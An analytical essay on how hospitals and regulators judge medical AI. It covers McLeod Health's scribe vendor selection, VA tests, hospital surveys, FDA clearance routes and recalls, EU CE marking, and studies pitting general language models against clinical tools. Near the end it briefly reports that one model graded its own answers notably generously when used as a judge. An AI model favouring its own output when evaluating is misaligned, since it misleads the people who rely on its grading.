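*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a non-profit group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, chose a vendor while trying not to be swayed by brands and sales pitches. Its leaders had expected a well-established vendor to suit them best.

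The team first screened vendors on credentials. It took candidates from two industry directories that health executives trust, then dropped vendors over concerns about data security, financial stability or the ability to serve a large organisation, which left four. It is sensible to start with checks that take little effort, since nobody can test every product on the market.

The team then wrote 15 scripts covering common visits in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, with difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Staff and hospital leaders played the patients, and three McLeod doctors conducted the visits. Three vendors recorded the visits live and had to hand over their notes immediately, without edits. The fourth worked from recordings, and the team later excluded it because of its price and contract terms.

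An administrator removed the vendors' names and distributed the notes as plain text. Twenty-five evaluators, including clinicians and billing staff, then ranked the three remaining vendors. Vendors earned three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Vendor 1 received 57 points, vendor 2 received 44 and vendor 3 received 25. The doctors among the evaluators put the vendors in the same order.

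The top two vendors next demonstrated their products inside Epic, McLeod's electronic record system. This round was not blinded. A vendor's representative played the clinician, and McLeod's chief medical informatics officer, who led the project, played the patient. Nearly 20 doctors watched both demonstrations and voted, and 90% favoured vendor 2. In separate reviews, the informatics and security teams also favoured vendor 2, citing voice commands within the record system, summaries of patients' charts and help with billing codes.

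The leaders had planned a side-by-side trial of the two finalists, but they cancelled it because the doctors and the technical teams agreed. The leaders gave vendor 2 a 90-day pilot instead.

### Bias or a concern for fit

A sceptic could say that a polished demonstration overturned a careful test. The doctors watched one rehearsed visit, knowing whose product it was, and nobody from McLeod operated it. Impressive extra features may have influenced their overall judgement. The blinded round had measured note quality, but the second round did not measure it again. The paper's lead author has also disclosed an invitation to join the vendor's advisory board. It came after he submitted the paper, so it could not have influenced him, but readers may still want to discount his enthusiasm a little.

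Deference to brand, at least, seems an unlikely cause. Frost reports that a lesser-known vendor outperformed a prominent competitor, and presents this as the result of the selection process. If he means that the lesser-known vendor won, the demonstration overcame the competitor's reputation by favouring features, not by showing that vendor 2 wrote better notes.

Vendor 1's lead of 57 points to 44 was also uncertain. Eight of the 25 evaluators named only a first choice, which gave their votes a large effect on the gap. If evaluators had no preference between the two vendors, a gap of 13 points or more would arise by chance about one time in six. The blinded round therefore gave moderate evidence that vendor 1 wrote better notes, and the leaders could reasonably give other considerations more weight.

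Fit with the record system is one such consideration, and it can matter more than accuracy even to a doctor who cares only about time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of vendor 1's notes and 8% of vendor 2's need five minutes of correction. Correcting vendor 2's notes then takes an average of nine seconds longer per note. If vendor 2's tighter integration saves 20 seconds of copying and clicking, it still saves 11 seconds a note overall. Over the 150,000 or so notes McLeod's clinicians have produced since the launch, that would save roughly 460 hours.

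If doctors miss one bad note in ten, however, vendor 2 leaves three more uncorrected notes per thousand, or 450 in 150,000. McLeod would then have to decide whether saving 460 hours of doctors' time is worth 450 more faulty records, some trivial and some perhaps dangerous. Unlike the blinded ranking or the demonstration, the side-by-side trial could have supplied the figures for that decision, because it would have shown how long each product took in practice and how often errors went uncorrected.

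The leaders had good reason to care about fit, but they judged it on weak evidence. A trial was still needed even though the doctors and technical teams agreed, because both groups had judged the features without measuring them in use.

The pilot did measure performance. Among 23 regular users, time spent on each note fell by 28%, and patients' ratings of how well doctors listened and explained things rose. But the pilot had no control group, the clinicians came from the most efficient 30%, and the analysis left out 16 active participants who had not used the tool enough. The results support the view that the product was worth having, but they can't show whether vendor 1's would have been better. Frost cites a randomised trial in which clinicians had meaningfully different experiences with different scribes, so the choice probably mattered.

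McLeod's test nonetheless weakens the argument that ordinary buyers cannot measure performance themselves. The group is larger than most American health systems, but it lacks the research infrastructure of a university hospital. Its simulation took several hours on two days. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a still smaller study, in which four researchers used paid licences to test each product on recordings of four simulated visits. The recordings came from a Canadian medical examination website, which also supplied transcripts and doctors' notes for comparison. The researchers operated the products themselves, so their scoring was almost certainly not blinded, but a clinic could copy the method for the price of the licences and some staff time.

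### A buyer large enough to test properly

The US Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. In February 2025 its simulation centre ran two AI scribes on the same visits. According to *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 16 specialists saw actors playing patients in cardiology, gastroenterology, neurology and cancer care, and some visits included an interpreter or a noisy interruption.

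In a later, larger comparison, researchers gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, UW Medicine (2026) reported in April. Six raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness and organisation without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. This design is close to the blinded evaluation that critics of AI procurement ask for.

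The Department of Veterans Affairs then decided to extend scribes gradually after pilots it considered successful, Robles reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (2026). In September the scribe company Abridge won a place on the department's contract, worth up to $775.7 million, according to Pennic's *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (2026). The researchers did not disclose which vendors they had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the products with the best notes won the work, and McLeod's experience is a reason not to assume they did.

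The department fits the earlier prediction that large buyers should test more. Ontario was also buying for many clinicians, but it gave its test 4% of the points, so a large buyer with good reason to test may still give the results little weight.

### What American hospitals report about their own testing

Surveys can show whether individual purchases are representative. The American Hospital Association asks hospitals each year about predictive AI, software that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital. This software differs from scribes, but the same institutions buy both. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated most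 or all of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%.

This is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that gatekeepers rely on credentials and neglect performance. The question was specifically about evaluation with data from the hospital or its health system, so a figure copied from a brochure should not count. Another 15% answered "don't know", and only about 3% said they had evaluated none.

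The survey is weaker evidence about purchasing, however. It covered models that hospitals already had, not tests done before purchase, and a hospital can evaluate a model's accuracy without comparing it with a rival's or acting on the result. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may have been reluctant to report that nobody had checked. Only 51% of hospitals replied, and the researchers could adjust their figures for size and location but not for the possibility that more diligent hospitals were likelier to reply. The 15% who didn't know are also troubling, since the survey went to the person thought to know most about the hospital's technology.

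Published figures also depend on how researchers count. University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy in the 2023 survey, while Chang and colleagues give 80% for the same year. The 61% figure is close to the 63% of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models, so the Minnesota team probably didn't count hospitals that had evaluated only a few.

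Differences between hospitals partly support the view that the cost of testing leads buyers to rely on credentials. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger group evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. A group can test a model once and use the result in many hospitals. Size alone made less difference, as 74% of the largest hospitals and 65% of the smallest evaluated most or all of their models. If the price of a test were the main obstacle, the gap between large and small hospitals would probably be wider.

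Local tests can greatly change a buyer's estimate of how well a model works. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 when outside researchers examined it, far below its advertised performance. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital that relied on the seller's figure would have expected a much more useful warning system than it got.

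### Why buyers favour the vendor they already have

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic record system. About half used models from other companies, and half had built some of their own. Of hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Some of that gap may arise because the leading system's customers are larger and richer.

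Scribe buyers show the same preference. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, reviewed several vendors "with a focus on EHR-integrated solutions" (EHR stands for electronic health record), according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*. It then piloted one product, which Microsoft now sells as Dragon Copilot, with a group that grew from 10 clinicians to more than 90 over eight months. Users gave positive feedback. As at McLeod, a trial of one product could show that it was useful, but not that it was the best available.

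An existing supplier has already passed the security review and signed a contract, and its software holds the patient records. For the compliance office, adding a feature to that software is far easier than approving a new supplier. Doctors benefit too, because they don't have to move text between programs. All three explanations predict this preference for existing suppliers, because the buyer avoids blame and saves money, while the seller gains from controlling the system that every rival has to connect to.

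These explanations predict different outcomes when a rival does clearly better in a convincing outside test. The result should persuade a buyer who only wants to save effort, but not one who fears blame. If the records vendor makes it hard for rivals to connect, the better product may perform worse once installed. A hospital that tests only finished integrations would then be measuring the vendor's control over connections as well as the quality of the notes.

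Hospitals with fewer resources depend most on these ready-made models. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 90% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used their record supplier's models, compared with 77% of other hospitals. Paige Nong, who led the Minnesota study, warns that off-the-shelf products may not suit local patients. Critical access hospitals are also less likely to discover a poor fit, since only 59% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 74% of the others.

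### Registration in Britain and model cards in America

Governments can make up for buyers' limited testing by requiring sellers to disclose more or to register their products. The Auditor General of Ontario cites NHS England as an example. In April 2025, NHS England told health service organisations to use only AI scribes registered by their makers as Class I medical devices with the British medicines and devices regulator. NHS England also expects vendors to meet clinical requirements that establish accuracy.

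This gives a scribe's maker legal duties that Ontario's approved vendors did not have. But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and for most products in it the maker declares that its own device conforms and registers it, with no outside body examining it. A hospital can therefore learn from a list of registered suppliers who has accepted responsibility for a claim, but not which of two registered scribes will record the right drug.

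American rules have relied on disclosure. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to give customers structured information, commonly known as model cards, about the predictive models they supply, such as the data behind a model and how its developer tested it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the use of AI in hospitals, treats lack of transparency as one of the most persistent obstacles to safe use. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping the model-card requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

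A model card is the seller's own account, so it is no stronger evidence than the seller's own test. It is still more useful to a buyer than a certificate, because it can show that the developer trained the model on patients quite unlike the buyer's. Large hospital groups could probably get the same information in negotiations or test the model themselves. Independent hospitals, most of which do not evaluate most of their models, would lose more if the cards disappeared.

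## What clearance of an AI medical device shows

A hospital that can't test an AI model itself may be reassured by a regulator's clearance. Clearance is a credential, but unlike a SOC 2 report, it often rests on some measurement of what the product does. How much a buyer can learn from it depends on the product's route to market and on what its maker tested.

### How 510(k) clearance works

Software needs clearance only if it counts as a medical device. Some programs that advise doctors don't count, provided that they meet several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for the advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Most AI products that do count go through the 510(k) process, which has four steps:

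1. The maker picks a predicate with the same intended use as its own device, such as marking suspicious spots on lung scans.
2. It compares the technology. The new device may work differently, for instance with a neural network instead of hand-written rules, if the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness.
3. It submits evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
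4. FDA reviewers ask for more data if they need it, then either find the device substantially equivalent or refuse it.

For AI that reads images, the evidence in the third step is usually a test on stored scans, with expert readings or biopsy results as the right answers. The maker reports the sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the software finds) and the specificity (the share of healthy cases it labels as healthy). Sometimes the maker also compares doctors' readings with and without the software. But the FDA does not require a clinical study for most AI devices that take this route, MedTech Dive reports. A maker can rely on bench tests, which check the software without patient cases, and on the device's resemblance to the predicate.

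The evidence therefore varies widely between products with the same clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 devices. Makers had tested 8.6% of them in a prospective trial, which recruits patients for the purpose, and 68.6% on existing patient data. The other 22.8% had no clinical testing. The untested share of new devices fell from 62% in 2017–2019 to under 20% in 2022–2024. Buyers can often learn which kind of evidence a product had from the summary the FDA publishes for most clearances, but not from the clearance alone.

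### How gaps pass down a chain of predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so evidence missing for the first device may also be missing for later ones. Suppose the first product in a chain found lung nodules accurately on stored scans, but nobody checked whether its patients lived longer. If each later product is cleared by matching the accuracy of the one before it, there is still no evidence about survival after ten clearances.

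Accuracy can also decline from one device to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first device finds 92% of cancers and reviewers accept any successor within two percentage points of its predicate. If five successors in a row are each two points worse than the last, the fifth finds 82%. A real chain need not decline like this, because makers usually try to improve their products and reviewers can look further back than the immediate predicate.

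The rules even let makers use predicates that have had a Class I recall, the most serious type, which signals a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a study of devices of all kinds that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could trace, 44.1% had gained clearance through a predicate that also had a Class I recall. A new device may not share its predicate's fault, but an equivalence claim gives reviewers no particular reason to look for it.

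### De Novo review and premarket approval

Two other routes ask for more evidence.

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, usually without a clinical trial |
| De Novo review | The device is new in kind but of low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness in its own right |
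| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

A successful De Novo review also creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k). In December 2023, for example, the FDA classified software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. It wrote the classification into its regulations in November 2026, with "special controls" against risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Every device in the category must meet these special controls, so they can stop some gaps from passing from one device to the next.

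Few AI products take a more demanding route than 510(k) clearance. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 877 came through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo review. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI authorisations between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

Premarket approval does not guarantee strong evidence either. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* summarises research on the approval of high-risk heart devices. That research found studies with short follow-up, no active control group and indirect measures of benefit.

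### A census of 1,357 devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
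| Trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit rather than patient-centred outcomes, which included death, major illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Three measured effects on workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 trials had fewer than 500 participants. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials.

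Makers had done more testing than the paper's title could suggest. Of the 903 devices that Hayes describes, makers reported a clinical performance study for 505, or 55.9%. They reported that there was none for almost a quarter, and did not specify either way for almost 20%. The studies were often limited. The most common design was retrospective, meaning that researchers used existing records, and fewer than a third of the studies gave any information about performance by sex. But they did measure performance, so a fair reading is that accuracy tests are common and outcome trials are very rare.

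Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for the rarity of outcome trials. Investors value start-ups by their progress towards clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps patients. If so, a company that paid for an outcome trial would gain little, much like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's used-car market.

### What the census could miss

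The researchers found trials mainly by extracting registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries. The FDA publishes each summary at clearance, so this method tends to miss trials that began later, when a company with a finished product is most likely to run one. An automated search of the medical literature for product names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission" could have caught some of these trials.

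MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. It started in 2021 and used Transpara, software that the FDA had first cleared in 2018, so the original clearance summary could not have mentioned the trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI in their introduction, but it appears to be missing from the 34 trials they count. They list 23 trials run only in the United States, ten international ones and one of unknown location, so MASAI could be among them only if they classed a Swedish trial as international or unknown.

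Finding MASAI would probably not have changed the census's count of devices with trials that measured patient-centred outcomes, because its researchers described it as a study of screening accuracy, which the census classed as an indirect measure. Even if the census had missed nine in ten trials with patient-centred outcomes, the true count would be 30 devices, or about 2%.

The census has other weaknesses. The researchers could not access some summaries in full, and companies may hold unpublished studies. They call all 34 trials prospective in the abstract but classify four as retrospective elsewhere in the paper. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't tell whether the shortage of trials is specific to AI or common to all medical devices.

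The paper's example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is not good evidence that clearance fails to catch bad products. The paper describes Watson as FDA-cleared and reports that it agreed with doctors in only 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. The two studies cited there concern only agreement with doctors, so they don't show that Watson was cleared. Software that advises doctors may also fall outside the device rules.

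### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events, which affected 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. But some devices were recalled many times, and only about 3.4% of the 950 devices were recalled in their first year.

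Most of the recalls involved devices without reported clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

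Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices that Hayes describes, 43 of which were recalled. The raw figures look as damaging as the earlier study's.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

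The gap shrank when the researchers took other characteristics into account. For an otherwise typical device, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but both estimates are very uncertain and their ranges overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero. Ren and colleagues still count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher, rather than the usual 95%.

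Hardware probably explains part of the difference between the raw and adjusted figures. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with physical equipment and for 2.1% of stand-alone software. A scanner can have faults unrelated to its AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists recalls for low battery life and a faulty locking mechanism, although about three-quarters of the recalls in that study involved software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and large public companies may well make more hardware.

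### What a link with recalls can show

Even a solid association would not prove that skipping a study causes recalls. Careless companies may both skip studies and write bad software, in which case requiring studies by law would prevent fewer recalls than if skipping them were the cause. The link would still be useful to a hospital, which only needs to predict which products will have problems. A clinical study would work like education in Spence's model, separating careful sellers from careless ones even if running it did not improve the product.

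Recalls are also a poor measure of safety. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) points out that companies recall devices for many reasons and can often fix the problem. A careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave in use. Software that misses an extra one in ten cancers may never be recalled, because nobody notices. None of the 70 orthopaedic devices had been recalled, although their makers had done no clinical testing on 16 of them.

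Stronger evidence before approval does not reliably mean fewer recalls. Premarket approval requires stronger evidence than 510(k) clearance. Yet Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. This is presumably because a pacemaker can fail in more dangerous ways than a thermometer. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35.2% of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval later had a serious recall. The strength of the original evidence mostly did not predict which ones, except that Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no control group and 6.3% of those whose study had a control group treated at the same time.

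### Notified bodies and the CE mark

In the European Union, a maker puts the CE mark on a device to show that it meets the law. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the maker can't declare conformity alone and must hire a notified body, which audits the company's quality system, reviews technical documents and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate.

In the worst known failure of this system, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold CE-marked breast implants but filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise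 visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a fault.

The EU's current device regulation, which took full effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. These visits resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the maker still picks and pays the notified body. Software should be easier to check than implants, because a notified body could run the version that hospitals use on scans the maker has never seen.

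Outsiders often can't judge the evidence behind a CE mark. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* found that little of this evidence was public and that makers relied heavily on studies of other devices, some of which had left the market or were known to be unsafe. A consultant quoted in the scoping review was asked when clinical evidence is sufficient and answered "no one knows". *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* reports that independent expert panels have mostly disagreed with notified bodies' assessments in their published opinions. It also warns that proposed EU changes would let makers use more data from "similar" devices. These findings mainly concern high-risk products such as implants, so they are only indirect evidence about AI software.

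### The case for accuracy tests

Regulators can argue that accuracy tests measure the right thing. Software that outlines the heart on a scan has one job, and comparing its outlines with experts' outlines shows directly how well it does that job. Requiring a trial of whether patients live longer would be odd for such software.

Outcome trials are also slow. Suppose screening software would cut deaths from a cancer over ten years from five to four per thousand people. With the conventions used earlier for AI scribes, a trial would need about 70,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up. By the end, hospitals would have replaced the software many times. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. By comparison, to show that one product finds 90% of cancers and another 85%, researchers would need about 680 cancer cases per product, which they could draw from an archive in weeks.

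Accuracy is weaker evidence when the software's value depends on what doctors do with its output. A correct alert may be useless because the doctor had already spotted the problem, or may lead to biopsies of growths that would never have caused harm. Trials that measure whether doctors make better decisions with the software would test this in months, without waiting for data on deaths.

Regulators also monitor products after they go on sale. Makers must report malfunctions, and the FDA collects reports of harm in a database called MAUDE. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published trials doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight. But Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found nothing on 22 of the 43 recalled AI devices. Imperfect matching of product names may explain some of the gaps.

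Recalls can also take a long time to finish. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called on the FDA and the health department to address limitations in their oversight of recalls.

### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence that makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage products after clearance. The FDA had not finished the guidance by October 2026, when it made the guidance a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

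The FDA moved faster on software updates, issuing its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). In these plans, makers set out the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts a plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Twelve of the 86 authorisations in Innolitics's count referred to such a plan. The plans partly solve the problem of outdated test results, though the maker does the retesting itself.

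In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that advises doctors. It will no longer enforce device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). On the same day it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which had adopted international principles (Akin, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026). The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger considered it unusual to make such changes without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

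The change leaves hospitals with more products that have no clearance to check. Buyers who wanted clearance mainly as protection might avoid these products or ask for another credential, while buyers who cared about performance would have a stronger reason to test them.

The FDA has yet to settle its approach to generative AI, whose output can vary even when the input stays the same. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that the paper was not guidance and set no expectations about evidence. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one question is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with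 widely varying advice.

Such a trade would rely more on monitoring that already misses a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A hospital could then use a new product early, and its maker would have a deadline for showing that it works.

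## Whether labels, brands and certificates predict performance

If gatekeepers rely on credentials because credentials are a reasonable substitute for testing, products with a certificate, a famous brand or a "clinical" label should usually perform better than products without one. If credentials mainly protect approvers or serve sellers, the difference could be small or reversed. The link between recalls and missing validation in medical devices is only indirect evidence. Researchers have measured performance more directly for medical and legal AI, for competing brands of AI model, and for a few older kinds of certificate.

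### What a certificate can tell a buyer

Buyers learn little from a certificate if most bad vendors hold it too. Suppose 50 of 100 vendors are good, and 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones hold a certificate. Then 45 good vendors and 35 bad ones are certified, so a certified vendor has a 56% chance of being good, compared with 50% for all vendors.

A missing certificate is more informative than a certificate. Only 5 of the 20 uncertified vendors (25%) are good. A compliance office that turns away uncertified vendors therefore acts sensibly, but 35 of the 80 it lets through are still bad.

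Each additional certificate helps only a little. It multiplies the odds that a vendor is good by 9/7, so two certificates raise the chance from 50% to 62%, and a buyer would need nine to reach 90%. These figures assume that each certificate gives new information. But a company that has prepared for a SOC 2 audit already has much of what it needs for ISO 27001, so the second certificate adds less than the first.

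A small test distinguishes good vendors from bad ones far better than a certificate does. Suppose good vendors' scribes write acceptable notes 95% of the time and bad vendors' scribes 75% of the time, and the buyer requires 44 acceptable notes out of 50. About 99% of good vendors would pass and about 2% of bad ones, so a vendor that passed would have a 98% chance of being good. Real vendors don't fall into two such distinct groups, and vendors of similar quality are harder to tell apart, but that is also true when using a certificate.

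### Medical AI against general-purpose models

Domain labels are easier to test than certificates because researchers can give a "clinical" product and a general one the same questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a long-established medical reference work. Many doctors use each of these products, but the general models did better. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version of the study in June 2026, with newer general models and a third stage.

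TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the results of a test whose first stage used 500 MedQA questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second stage used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors.

| System | Type | MedQA, correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
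|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Medical | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Medical | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude answered 451 questions correctly and OpenEvidence 448, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini's lead of 39 answers is unlikely to be chance. The HealthBench gaps are wider, but they depend more on who does the scoring.

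In the third stage, the researchers collected 100 questions that doctors had put to AI models. In a randomised review, twelve clinicians judged the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, with three clinicians assessing each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models outperformed the medical tools on average and on most individual questions. The medical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

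Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that both makers objected. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper, arguing that general models may have seen the public benchmark questions and answers during training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same concern and added that it could bias the panel of three AI models that graded the first two stages. The researchers had created the third stage in response, so the objection is much weaker there. UpToDate complained that the sample of real questions was small, that outsiders could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their scoring criteria and some sample questions but not the full set.

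OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and wrote the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of the journal and its institutions. A grudge could have influenced the team's choice of benchmarks, but hardly the clinicians, who did not know which system's answers they were reading. OpenEvidence, which investors valued at $12 billion in early 2026, has a larger interest in the outcome than the researchers do.

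The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi raised a different problem with the third stage. She thinks an overall ranking rewards general models for writing fluently. She still found this stage the most convincing, as did Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research centre. Neither took part in the study.

### A rival study with the opposite result

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion with a larger panel. They had 149 practising American doctors compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

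The researchers calculated how often doctors preferred each system, minus how often they preferred its competitor. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer. Its widest lead was 39 points, for the quality of its sources. Doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of their comparisons and less accurate in 15%, but had no preference in the other 40%.

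The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, and the company generated the surveys and emailed them to doctors. Spichak reports that it also paid the doctors. The academics had chosen their main analysis in advance, and they published the questions, answers, ratings and code, so others can check the calculations. But doctors who use OpenEvidence may ask it the sort of question it answers well, and publishing the data does not remove that advantage. Feng and colleagues tried to address this by adding 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence still led, but its margin on accuracy fell to 14 points.

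About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style. OpenEvidence also led among graders without accounts, though by less. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. The median doctor took about two minutes to submit a comparison, enough time to form an impression but not to check the references. Doctors who rated the same pair agreed only modestly more often than chance.

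The two studies got different results even on HealthBench. OpenEvidence came far behind when AI judges applied fixed criteria, but first when doctors picked the better of two answers. The grading method probably explains some of the difference, though the general models and questions were not identical and OpenEvidence may have changed between the tests. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others quite differently, and that GPT-5.5 graded its own answers notably generously.

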